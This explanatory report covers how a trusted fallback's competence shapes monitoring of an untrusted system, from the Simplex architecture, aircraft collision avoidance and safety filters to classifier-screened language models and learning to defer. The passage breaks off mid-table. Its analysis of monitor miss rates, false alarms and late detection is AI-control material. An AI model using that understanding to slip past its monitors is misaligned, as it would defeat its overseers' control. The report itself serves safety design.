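# How the competence of a trusted fallback limits the use of an untrusted model

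## What is a trusted fallback, and when does it take over?

A trusted fallback takes over a task when a more capable but less dependable system, the untrusted model, looks likely to do harm. The fallback can be a simple computer program, a fixed emergency manoeuvre, a weaker AI model or a person. The untrusted model does the work most of the time. It is called untrusted because nobody has been able to assure its good behaviour, though it may behave well on almost every occasion. A monitor decides whether it may proceed with each action or request.

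Control engineers have worked with trusted fallbacks since the 1990s, and AI companies now release language models in a similar arrangement. In both fields, the operator wants to use as much of the capable, untrusted system's ability as safety allows. That amount may depend on the fallback, since handing over control only helps if the fallback can handle the situation.

### The Simplex architecture

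The standard design in control engineering is the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. Lui Sha, one of its developers, set out the wider idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, described Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms, one for safety and one for features.

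A Simplex system has a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path. Its high-performance controller learned to steer by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. Its fallback is an established geometric rule that steers towards a point further along the path. At every control step, the decision module predicts where the robot would be one step later if it followed the learned controller's command. If the geometric rule could still bring the robot back safely from there, the robot follows the command. Otherwise the geometric rule takes over and keeps control for a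 minimum period, because rapid switching can destabilise a robot that either controller would keep stable alone.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers certify the fallback and the decision module in advance, so the system stays under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs. The decision module doesn't have to work out whether a command is good, which may be impossible. Sha argues in a 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, that the module only needs to know that the system would still be stable after carrying the command out. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest.

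The untrusted part of a system can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Sha's example is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

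Researchers now often call a monitor and fallback of this kind a safety filter, or shield. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines the filter by its fallback policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action), its monitor and its intervention scheme (the rule for overriding actions). Some schemes replace an unsafe action outright. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that others use optimisation to shift the action to a safe one.

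### Screened language models and human supervision

Anthropic used the same parts when it released the language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 is the untrusted model, mainly because a malicious user might get harmful help from it. The monitor is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When they flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified of the change.

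The comparison with Simplex has limits. An aircraft's monitor can let a doubtful command pass as long as recovery is still possible afterwards. Nobody can take back attack code once a hostile user has it, so a classifier has to judge the content itself. Simplex's mathematical guarantees do not carry over either. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) points out that language-model agents go wrong through faulty probabilistic reasoning and failures to follow protocol, whereas older safety engineering dealt with hardware faults and explicit logic errors. It treats adapting that engineering to agents as an open problem. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for the advice that language models give in industrial plants, borrows only the separation of roles, in which the model proposes an action and an independent evaluator decides whether it is eligible.

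In a human-supervised system, a person decides when the fallback takes over. The EU's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A supervisor who reverses a decision and makes a new one is both the monitor and the fallback, while one who presses the stop button is only the monitor, because the fallback is the halt.

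### Kinds of fallback, and why people trust them

The fallbacks in use differ a good deal in how much of the job they can carry on with:

- A fixed manoeuvre, such as the F-16's roll and 5g pull. A related system for avoiding mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres.
- A verified controller, which can continue the task, usually less well. The baseline mission planner on Phan and colleagues' experimental rover sends it back to the last power station it visited, so that it never runs out of charge.
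- A weaker model, such as Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5.
- A person, such as the driver who takes the wheel when an automated car reaches its limits.
- A plain stop or refusal. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list simple halt procedures among the typical jobs of a safe controller. For road vehicles, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the end point a minimal-risk condition.

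One arrangement may use several fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the later Fable versions hand most blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are refused, with no substitute answer.

Stopping is often the cautious choice for a chatbot, but it may be dangerous for a system already in motion. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Refusal to Recovery* with language models steering a simulated car past obstacles. A monitor that could only stop had the lowest failure rate of the guardrails they compared, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the car could crash. A real car at speed would keep moving when its controller declined to steer. Even in the simulation, the car reached its goal no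 more often with this monitor than with no guardrail.

The reasons for trusting a fallback also vary. A simple controller can be trusted because engineers have verified it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, explains that simple construction lets engineers apply formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. A fallback can also be trusted because its design has been used for a long time. The Boeing 777's backup controller uses control laws from the older 747. By Sha's account, those laws had been in use for over 25 years and were thoroughly understood.

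A weaker model can instead be trusted because it lacks the ability to cause the harm that is feared. Anthropic designed Fable's safeguards to keep users away from the most advanced hacking and biology capabilities. Opus 4.8 doesn't have those capabilities, so it can't give them to users, even though Anthropic has no proof that it behaves well. Opus also has its own safety systems. This trust covers only that harm and doesn't ensure that the weaker model's answers will be right.

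People are accountable, rather than verified or weak in this sense. An employer can train them and give them authority, and others can hold them responsible for their decisions. Under a recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. The wrong person can also be held accountable. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, says that responsibility should not pass to the "fallback user" while the automated system is driving.

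Even a well-verified fallback is safe only in the right circumstances. The requirements for Auto GCAS forbid the manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling, and at very low speed. More generally, two of the main reasons to trust a fallback are that it is simple enough to verify and that it is weak, and both are also reasons to expect it to do the job badly.

### Measuring what the arrangement costs

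Suppose a couple drive to work using a navigation app that sends them down back lanes. The lanes save ten minutes over the main road but sometimes flood in winter. The passenger checks the flood reports and can veto a lane, in which case they take the main road, which never floods. The app is the untrusted model, the passenger is the monitor and the main road is the fallback. The app's policy is its rule for choosing the next turn from the couple's position and destination. The reward, which measures how well a policy does its job, is the number of minutes saved.

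The lane is flooded on 10 of 200 trips and clear on the other 190. The passenger vetoes it 8 times when it is flooded and 19 times when it is clear.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of all actions in which the fallback replaces the untrusted model | 27 of 200, or 13.5% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks | 19 of 190, or 10% |
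| Miss rate | Share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| Lost value | Drop in performance compared with letting the untrusted model act whenever it would in fact have been safe | 19 × 10 = 190 minutes |

The 8 justified vetoes lost no value, because taking a flooded lane would have saved no time. The 2 misses count separately, as harm. Conservatism means intervening when the untrusted model would have been safe, as the passenger did 19 times. A more nervous passenger would miss fewer floods but veto more clear lanes.

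A high override rate can result from a weak primary system, so it does not by itself show that the overrides are too conservative. If half the lanes the app suggested were under water, a perfect passenger would veto half the trips without a single false alarm. Pandya and colleagues similarly argue that a good guardrail has to intervene often when the underlying language model is weak. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly use time under backup control to compare safety filters that share the same primary controller.

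The reported takeover rate also depends on whether one counts sessions or time steps. Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Pandya and colleagues' guardrail intervened in 62% of time steps in one test, where it advised a language model that stood in for a human driver. These two rates are not comparable, because a session may contain dozens of requests and only one override.

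### How a better fallback could help

The claim to be tested is that a more competent fallback lets an operator use more of an untrusted model's ability at the same level of safety. Safety alone does not require a competent fallback, because *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives a theorem under which a safety filter works with any fallback, provided that the monitor accurately predicts whether that fallback would succeed. If the fallback is poor, the monitor has to step in sooner. The fallback's competence could still affect how much freedom the untrusted model has and how much is lost each time the monitor steps in, and it could do so in three ways.

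When a fallback must take over depends partly on which situations it can recover from. Hobbs and colleagues picture a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. No brakes can prevent the crash at that point, so a monitor has to intervene much earlier. Better brakes would let the driver go faster and get closer to the wall before the monitor had to intervene. Sha writes that the Boeing 777's sophisticated normal controller should keep the plane within the range of conditions where the backup controller, derived from the 747's, can stabilize it. If the backup could stabilize the plane in a wider range of conditions, the normal controller could use that wider range too.

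How well the fallback does the job also matters, because it determines how much performance is lost in each override. Sha uses sorting a list as an example. A fast sorting program that nobody has verified runs first, under a timer. If it fails to finish in time, or a check shows that its output is out of order, a verified but slow program called BubbleSort sorts the list instead. The answer is always correct, and the slow program determines the worst-case performance. For a million items, BubbleSort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method needs around 20 million. Replacing BubbleSort with a faster verified program improves the worst case without changing the untrusted program.

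The fallback's competence also affects how strict the monitor can be. If an override does little harm, so does a false alarm, and the monitor can be stricter. If the main road were only two minutes slower than the lanes, the passenger could veto half of all the clear lanes and still lose no more than the original 190 minutes. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lifts with fighter aircraft. It is acceptable for a lift door to reopen for no reason fairly often, since people can nearly always take the stairs. For Auto GCAS, one pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

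Fable 5 is consistent with this pattern but does not prove it. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and called an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal". But it said it chose caution because it wanted to release the model both safely and quickly, and it might have accepted many false alarms even if refusal had been the only fallback.

All three routes depend on the monitor calling the fallback in time. Pandya and colleagues tested one recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove the simulated car throughout, close to the 85.2% of their best benchmark. They then used a monitor to decide when that policy should take over, but trained the monitor to detect only whether the next action would cause a crash. The success rate barely improved, because the monitor could not reliably raise the alarm while there was still room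 to steer away.

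## How does the fallback's competence change what the whole system is worth?

The easiest case to work out is a system that handles many separate tasks, where nothing that happens in one affects the next. Screening unrelated requests to a chatbot is roughly like this. The average value of such a system depends on seven quantities:

- u, the value of a harmless task when the untrusted model does it
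- t, the value of a task when the trusted fallback does it
- q, the chance that the untrusted model's action would be harmful
- H, the damage from a harmful action that goes ahead
- f, the monitor's false alarm rate
- r, the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, which is one minus the miss rate
- c, the cost of a handover, such as a delay or a person's time

Each task can end in one of four ways. If the action would be harmless, the monitor either lets it through, which earns u, or raises a false alarm, which earns t − c. If the action would be harmful, the monitor either catches it, which again earns t − c, or misses it, which costs H. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives the average value per task, V:

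V = (1 − q)[(1 − f)u + f(t − c)] + q[r(t − c) − (1 − r)H]

This holds if the fallback never causes the harm in question and does equally well on every task.

The override rate, w, is (1 − q)f + qr, the false alarms plus the justified overrides. The fallback's value counts only on overridden tasks, so a small gain in t raises V by w times that gain. If the fallback takes over 5% of tasks, raising t by 0.10 adds 0.005 to V.

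Each false alarm replaces u with t − c, so the lost value per task is (1 − q)f(u − t + c). For the couple with the navigation app, that is 0.95 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.95 minutes per trip, or the same 190 minutes over 200 trips.

An operator could also drop the untrusted model and give every task to the fallback, earning t each time. Subtracting t from V gives the advantage of keeping the model:

V − t = (1 − q)(1 − f)(u − t) − wc − q(1 − r)(H + t)

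The untrusted model adds an extra u − t on every harmless task it completes. Those gains have to outweigh the losses from handovers and missed harms. Each missed harm reduces the system's value by H, plus the t that the fallback would have added on that task. The gains shrink to zero as t approaches u, so there is no reason to risk using the untrusted model if the fallback is just as good.

### A better fallback can mean less use of the model

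Suppose a harmless task is worth 1 when the untrusted model does it, and each harmful action subtracts 1,000. The model would do something harmful once in 1,000 tasks. Handing a task to the fallback loses no value in itself. Without a monitor, the model is worth slightly less than nothing, because every 1,000 tasks add 999 from the harmless ones and subtract 1,000 for the harmful one.

The operator can choose a loose monitor or a strict one:

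| | Loose monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate (f) | 5% | 30% |
| Share of harmful actions caught (r) | 90% | 99% |
| Override rate (w) | 5.1% | 30.1% |
| Harmful actions let through | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| V with a poor fallback (t = 0.6) | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| V with a good fallback (t = 0.9) | 0.895 | 0.960 |

Moving to the strict monitor prevents nine harmful actions in every 100,000 tasks, which is worth 0.09 per task, but it adds false alarms on about a quarter of all tasks. Each extra false alarm reduces the value by 0.4 with the poor fallback. That averages about 0.10 per task, slightly more than the value of the harm prevented. The reduction is only 0.1 per false alarm with the good fallback, or about 0.025 per task. The strict monitor is better once t passes about 0.64.

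With the good fallback, using the untrusted model under the loose monitor earns less than the 0.900 the fallback would earn alone. An operator who improved the fallback but kept the loose monitor would do better to switch the untrusted model off. With the strict monitor, the untrusted model is worth keeping until t reaches about 0.986.

The operator gets most of the benefit of the better fallback only by also changing the monitor. Raising t from 0.6 to 0.9 adds only 0.015 to the system's value if the operator keeps the loose monitor, but 0.080 if the operator also switches to the strict one. With the strict monitor, the untrusted model does about 70% of the tasks instead of 95%, and a tenth as many harmful actions get through.

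Here the operator uses the model less with the better fallback, because being cautious loses less value. This goes against the idea that a competent fallback lets an operator use more of the model. Suppose instead that a regulator allowed only one harmful action per 100,000 tasks. The operator would then need the strict monitor with either fallback, and the model would do 70% of the tasks in both cases, but the better fallback would raise V from 0.870 to 0.960.

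A large loss at each handover can cancel out a fallback's competence, because the choice between the monitors depends on t − c, the fallback's competence minus that loss. If each handover to the good fallback lowered the result by 0.3, the system would again be worth more with the loose monitor (0.880) than with the strict one (0.870). Either system would be worth less than the fallback working alone, which needs no handovers.

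Operators who count only harmful incidents will not notice these costs. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) considers an AI system that has deteriorated until it fails more often than its fallback. If each failure does one unit of harm, withdrawing the system is worthwhile only when the fallback's cost per task is less than the drop in the failure rate. For example, if withdrawal would cut failures from 8% to 3%, the fallback must cost less than 0.05 units per task. A measure that counts only failures favours withdrawal however much the fallback costs. deVadoss argues that rules on reporting serious incidents have this flaw when they omit how often people have to step in and what that costs.

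### Setting the threshold case by case

Monitors often give each action a score, and the operator decides where to draw the line. Suppose the score is s, the chance that this particular action would be harmful. Letting it through is worth (1 − s)u − sH on average, and handing the task over is worth t − c. The monitor should therefore let the action through only if

s < (u − t + c) / (u + H)

With the figures above, the limit is about 1 in 2,500 for the poor fallback and 1 in 10,000 for the good one. A false alarm loses a quarter as much value with the good fallback, so the limit is four times as strict.

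Rules of this kind go back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject inputs it is unsure about. Under Chow's rule, the system abstains when the expected loss from its best guess is greater than a fixed penalty for rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-category example in which the penalty is 0.2 for rejecting and 1 for a mistake, so the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

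It may be hard to put a number on the harm of a rejection, especially when the harm comes in different units. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that an operator does not need that number. The operator might set a maximum error rate and accept as many cases as possible within it, or set the share of cases to accept and aim for the fewest errors. Either way, the best rule is still to accept cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off, sometimes with a random choice for cases exactly at the cut-off.

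Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, as if whoever handled the rejected cases were equally good at all of them. Learning to defer, a newer line of research, drops this assumption. It trains a classifier together with a "rejector", which assigns each case to either the classifier or an expert. In this report's terms, the classifier is the untrusted model, the rejector is the monitor and the expert is the fallback.

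*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that a system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that case. If deferring carries the same penalty every time, the problem reduces to Chow's. In the experiments in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on the method, models that learned to defer were more accurate than ordinary rejection models at every rate of deferral because they adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses.

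Handing over cases when the model is unsure can lead to the opposite decisions from handing them over when the fallback is more likely to be right. Suppose an untrusted model is 70% likely to be right on a hard case and 95% likely on an easy one, while the fallback's chances are 50% and 97%. A monitor that hands over whenever the model is less than 80% sure will hand over the hard case and leave the easy one with the model. To get the most right answers, it should leave the hard case with the model and hand over the easy one.

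Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied this problem in cascades, where a model that needs little compute answers first and may pass the input to one that needs more. The best rule is to pass the input on when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than a margin set by the extra compute. Using only the first model's confidence works just as well if the second model is equally reliable on every input, but it can fail badly if the second model is a specialist that does well on some inputs and poorly on the rest.

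A trusted fallback is often weaker than the model it replaces, unlike the second model in a cascade, which is usually the stronger one. A weak fallback may well do worst on the hard cases that a cautious monitor is most likely to hand over. Handing them over can still be right if the untrusted model might do serious harm and the fallback can't, because a wrong answer then matters little compared with H. If the only danger is a wrong answer, whether the handover helps depends on the fallback's accuracy on those cases.

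Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out the threshold for a person who can either accept an AI's recommendation or solve the problem unaided. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs m, and solving the problem costs c in effort. If the person is right with probability a, they should accept the recommendation only when the AI's confidence is at least

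a − c / (1 + m)

With c = 0.5 and m = 1, the AI must be right at least 75% of the time to be worth using if the person is always right, and at least 65% of the time if the person is right 90% of the time. A more accurate person should therefore use the AI less, as in the example with the two monitors. When mistakes are very harmful, the effort hardly matters, and the minimum is close to the person's own accuracy.

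The fallback's strengths also affect what the untrusted model should be good at. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier is too simple to fit both. If engineers train the classifier on its own, it is fitted to the whole population and does badly on both groups. It should instead specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

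Bansal and colleagues tested a similar idea by training classifiers to maximise the expected score of the AI and person together, with mixed results. When a simple classifier was trained this way to predict deaths from hospital records, its accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points and the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the expected score relied on the classifier's own confidence, and the score based on actual decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

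A fallback's competence may also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A deferral threshold that suits the early figure sends the radiologists too many cases by noon. The paper's system adjusts by tracking whether the expert's recent decisions were right, and it beat standard methods in tests with simulated experts. But it can only check the expert on cases it has handed over, so its estimate of the expert's competence may go out of date when it rarely defers.

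### When a takeover spoils the task

Taking over mid-task may ruin work that was going well. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, measured this trade-off for robots in simulation. They used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, without retraining them. A small added network estimates the chance that the current attempt will fail. If the estimate is too high, a controller moves the robot's arm back along its recent path, then lets the same model try again.

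Let F be the share of attempts that fail without any intervention and S the share that succeed. If the intervention rescues a fraction g of the failures and disrupts a fraction d of the successes, the success rate changes by gF − dS. The intervention therefore pays only if

d / g < F / S

One of the models, π0.5, succeeded 124 times for every failure on a set of tasks called LIBERO-Object. Disrupting 1% of those successes would lose more than rescuing every failure could gain. A smaller model, SmolVLA, had only 1.6 successes per failure on the longer tasks of LIBERO-Long, so rescuing its failures could help far more.

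The results broadly follow this pattern. On LIBERO-Long, backtracking raised SmolVLA's success rate from 61.0% to 68.4%, and π0.5's from 94.7% to 96.3%. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 gained 0.16 points, while SmolVLA and a third model each lost 0.20. Landeg and Tambe note that g and d may also differ between sets of tasks, so the failure rate may not explain all of the difference.

Both g and d depend on the monitor and the fallback. The rescued share, g, is the share of failures caught in time multiplied by the chance that the fallback can save them. The disrupted share, d, is the rate of unnecessary takeovers multiplied by the chance that such a takeover ruins the task. A competent fallback saves more tasks and ruins fewer, so it can make a monitor worth using even if it often triggers unnecessary takeovers.

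Landeg and Tambe's tests on π0.5 show that the recovery method can determine whether intervening helps or hurts. With the alarm set to go off at an estimated 90% chance of failure, moving the arm back a fixed 50 steps raised success on LIBERO-Long by 0.84 points compared with no intervention. With the same detector and alarm setting, a variable retreat of 50 to 150 steps lowered it by 1.92 points, possibly because the longer retreats used up too much of the limited time for each attempt. When the alarm was set to 99%, the difference between the two methods was too small to be clear.

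Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found the same trade-off in language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. When a separate critic model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, and the same agent continued. In the symbols above, their condition for a benefit is F > d/(g + d), a rearrangement of the earlier condition.

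In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the agent failed about 89% of the time. The critic's interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervening helps overall only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, which it did here. In the full test, intervening raised the success rate by up to 2.8 percentage points. On a question-answering test where another agent normally succeeded 64% of the time, the same critic's interventions cut the success rate to between 35% and 39%.

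Better prediction would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even a critic that stepped in only on runs that were going to fail would have raised success on the question-answering test by 4 to 8 points. The agents often could not recover after a correction, even when the critic was right to step in.

A more capable replacement may do much better. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) describes a system that hands work from a cheaper agent to a stronger one partway through a task. It switched on 254 of 274 ALFWorld tasks, usually within the first 13 actions. Compared with letting the cheaper agent finish, switching turned 113 failures into successes and two successes into failures. These results are only roughly comparable with those of Vasudev and colleagues, who tested different agents. Safety arrangements also usually switch in the opposite direction, from a stronger untrusted agent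 to a weaker trusted one.

### Actions that change later options

All of these calculations treat each task, or each complete attempt, as separate from the next. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) argue that this makes standard methods for deferring short-sighted. In their example, an AI system recommends that a patient stay on pills while a doctor would switch to an injection. Waiting too long to switch could do damage that the doctor can't reverse, even if one more day of pills looks harmless. Their method compares handing over now with handing over one step later, allowing for further handovers after that, so it may call the doctor before anything has gone wrong.

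A handover can also reduce the fallback's capacity to take the next one. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass difficult questions to human experts with a limited queue. The system should defer only when the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds a threshold that depends on how full the queue is. When the queue is full, the system has to accept the answer. A run of false alarms could therefore leave no expert free for a dangerous case later.

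An action in a moving vehicle may do no harm in itself but still leave the fallback unable to prevent a crash, as with the car heading for the wall. The untrusted controller therefore has to stay within the recoverable set, the situations from which the fallback can still bring the system to safety. A better fallback could enlarge that set and give the controller more freedom, the opposite of what happened in the example with the two monitors.

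## How does a backup controller decide where an untrusted controller may go?

In a moving system, the untrusted controller may go only where the fallback could still keep the system safe, so a more capable fallback allows it more freedom. Suppose a car's fallback brakes in a straight line at a constant rate b. From speed v, it stops the car in v²/(2b) metres. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a fallback that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres, and one that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25. With 50 metres of free road, the untrusted controller may therefore drive at up to 20 m/s with the weaker fallback and about 28 m/s with the stronger one.

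The highest permitted speed at a distance d is √(2bd), so doubling the braking rate raises it by about 41% at every distance. In fog that always hides the road beyond 50 metres, a car would take 50 seconds to cover a kilometre with the gentle fallback and about 35 with the strong one. The override rate might not show this difference, because the filter would never override an untrusted controller that kept to the limit by itself.

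A fallback can also be weaker than the machine it controls. Engineers might limit its braking to 4 m/s² to avoid skidding on wet roads, although the brakes can reach 8 m/s² on dry ones. The untrusted controller must then keep to the lower speed that this braking allows, even on dry roads. The largest region any fallback could allow is the viability kernel, the set of all situations from which some possible controller could keep the system safe forever.

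### Recoverable and filter-inactive sets

For most complicated machines, computing the viability kernel takes too long, so designers often start from a manoeuvre they already know, such as braking, and work out where it succeeds. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters of this kind.

A system's state describes its condition at a given moment, which for a car would include its position and speed. The recoverable set of a backup policy contains the states from which the policy, if it took over at once, would keep the system safe for a fixed time, called the backup horizon, and bring it into a terminal set by the end of that time. The terminal set is a group of states where the same policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, this could mean standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues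 suggest circling in a safe area. Because the policy can keep the system safe from there, an accurate forecast of a few seconds is enough to guarantee safety for as long as the system runs.

The filter-inactive set contains the states in which the filter passes on the untrusted command unchanged. It depends on the untrusted controller and the filter's rule as well as on the fallback. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from a wall, is only just recoverable with the 4 m/s² fallback. If the untrusted controller is braking at 4 m/s², the filter can pass on its command, but if the controller is holding its speed, the filter has to override it.

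When two filters give the same guarantee, the one with the larger inactive set intervenes in fewer states. It usually has a lower override rate over a whole journey too, but not always, because the two filters may lead the system into different states.

### Three filters built on a backup manoeuvre

All three filters in the review need a backup policy, a terminal set and a model that predicts how the system will move, but they use the prediction differently.

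A filter based on backup control barrier functions (backup CBFs) gradually adjusts the untrusted command to keep the system inside the recoverable set. At each moment, the filter predicts the path that the backup policy would take from the current state. It calculates the safety margin at points along that path and at its end, where the system should be inside the terminal set. It then limits how fast each margin may shrink, with tighter limits for smaller margins. If the untrusted command meets all the limits, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest command that does.

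In the braking example, let m be the spare distance, meaning the free road minus the distance the fallback needs to stop. If the car holds a speed v, m shrinks by v metres every second. It shrinks faster if the car accelerates, because the stopping distance also grows. Suppose the filter lets m shrink by no more than κm metres per second, where κ is a number the designer chooses. The car's acceleration, a, must then satisfy

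a ≤ b(κm/v − 1)

With κ = 1 and the 8 m/s² fallback, a car travelling at 20 m/s has these limits:

| Free road | Spare distance (m) | Highest acceleration the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 25 metres | 2 m/s² |
| 45 metres | 20 metres | 0 (hold speed) |
| 35 metres | 10 metres | −4 m/s² (brake) |
| 25 metres | 0 | −8 m/s² (brake fully) |

Under the 4 m/s² fallback, a car with 50 metres of free road has no spare distance and must brake at the full 4 m/s². Under the stronger fallback, it could still speed up. A larger κ would delay the intervention but make it more sudden. At κ = 10, the car with the stronger fallback could hold 20 m/s until 27 metres from the wall, but would then have to go from no braking to full braking as its spare distance fell from two metres to zero.

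Model predictive shielding (MPS) uses the same one-step prediction as the delivery robot's Simplex system. The backup policy takes over completely if one more interval under the untrusted controller would leave it unable to reach the terminal set safely. With updates every 0.1 seconds, a car holding 20 m/s travels two metres between them. MPS would therefore let the untrusted controller drive until the car was less than 27 metres from the wall with the strong fallback, or 52 metres with the gentle one, and then apply the fallback's full braking. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such abrupt switching can wear out machinery and be unpleasant for passengers.

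The third filter, gatekeeper, makes the same prediction as MPS but tries many switching times. It searches for the longest time the untrusted controller could run and still hand over safely to the backup policy. If that time is longer than zero, the untrusted controller stays in control, and the filter may use that result for several updates before searching again. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

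### Judging safety by the backup manoeuvre

Trying later switching times helps when the fallback will be easier to use further on. Suppose a car's fallback is to pull onto the hard shoulder and stop, and a clear bridge ahead has no hard shoulder and takes ten seconds to cross. Shortly before the bridge, MPS finds that driving on for one more interval would leave the car with nowhere to pull over, so it stops the car on the near side, even though driving across would have been safe. If gatekeeper searches 12 seconds ahead, it finds that the car can cross first and pull over on the far side, so it lets the car continue. Trying later times doesn't help a car that is driving steadily towards a wall, because the car becomes harder to stop with every metre.

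Kim and colleagues call this source of caution "safety evaluation on backup". The filter checks whether the backup manoeuvre would work, so it may override the untrusted controller even when carrying on would have been safe. Backup CBFs have the same problem, since all their limits come from the predicted backup path. The problem is smaller with gatekeeper, but if gatekeeper searched only five seconds ahead, it too would stop the car before the bridge.

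The extra freedom is risky because the car is outside the recoverable set while it is on the bridge, and its safety depends on predicting what the untrusted controller will do for the next several seconds. That prediction may be reliable for a simple program that the filter can simulate, but it would be harder to make for a human pilot or a learned controller that sometimes behaves unexpectedly. Safety filters normally don't depend on how the untrusted controller works internally, and gatekeeper loses part of that advantage when it predicts far ahead.

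Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper's inactive set contains all of MPS's, provided that gatekeeper searches at least one update interval ahead. If switching to the backup controller after one interval is safe, gatekeeper will find that option too. MPS is therefore a special case of gatekeeper that tries only one switching time.

A slightly weaker result holds for backup CBFs. If the backup CBF is inactive at a state and at every nearby state in the recoverable set, the untrusted controller can run from that state for at least a short time without leaving the recoverable set. The backup policy could then take over, so gatekeeper would accept the state. The proof covers only the interior of the backup CBF's inactive set, because at the edge there may be no such period. In practice, gatekeeper also tries only whole update intervals, so it could reject a state where the period is shorter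 than one interval.

The review does not prove an inclusion in either direction between model predictive shielding (MPS) and backup control barrier functions (CBFs). In the braking example, which one intervenes first depends on κ and the update interval.

### The review's simulations

In the review's simplest test, a robot passes a circular obstacle. The untrusted controller follows a line on one side, and the backup policy steers to a line on the other. MPS and the backup CBF intervene in many states from which the robot could safely have continued and switched to the backup later. Gatekeeper does not intervene in a visibly larger region.

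In another test, a robot has to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle repeatedly sweeps through it. The obstacle fills the hallway's width and moves at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy sends the robot into a pocket in the side wall. With MPS or the backup CBF, the robot returns to the pocket every time the obstacle approaches and never reaches its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot enters the pocket once, leaves when the filter finds a later time at which it could safely switch to the backup policy, and reaches the goal.

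The last test uses a simulated five-lane motorway. The car's own lane is clear, the next lane has a moving obstacle, and the backup policy changes to an empty lane beyond it.

| | Backup CBF | MPS | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
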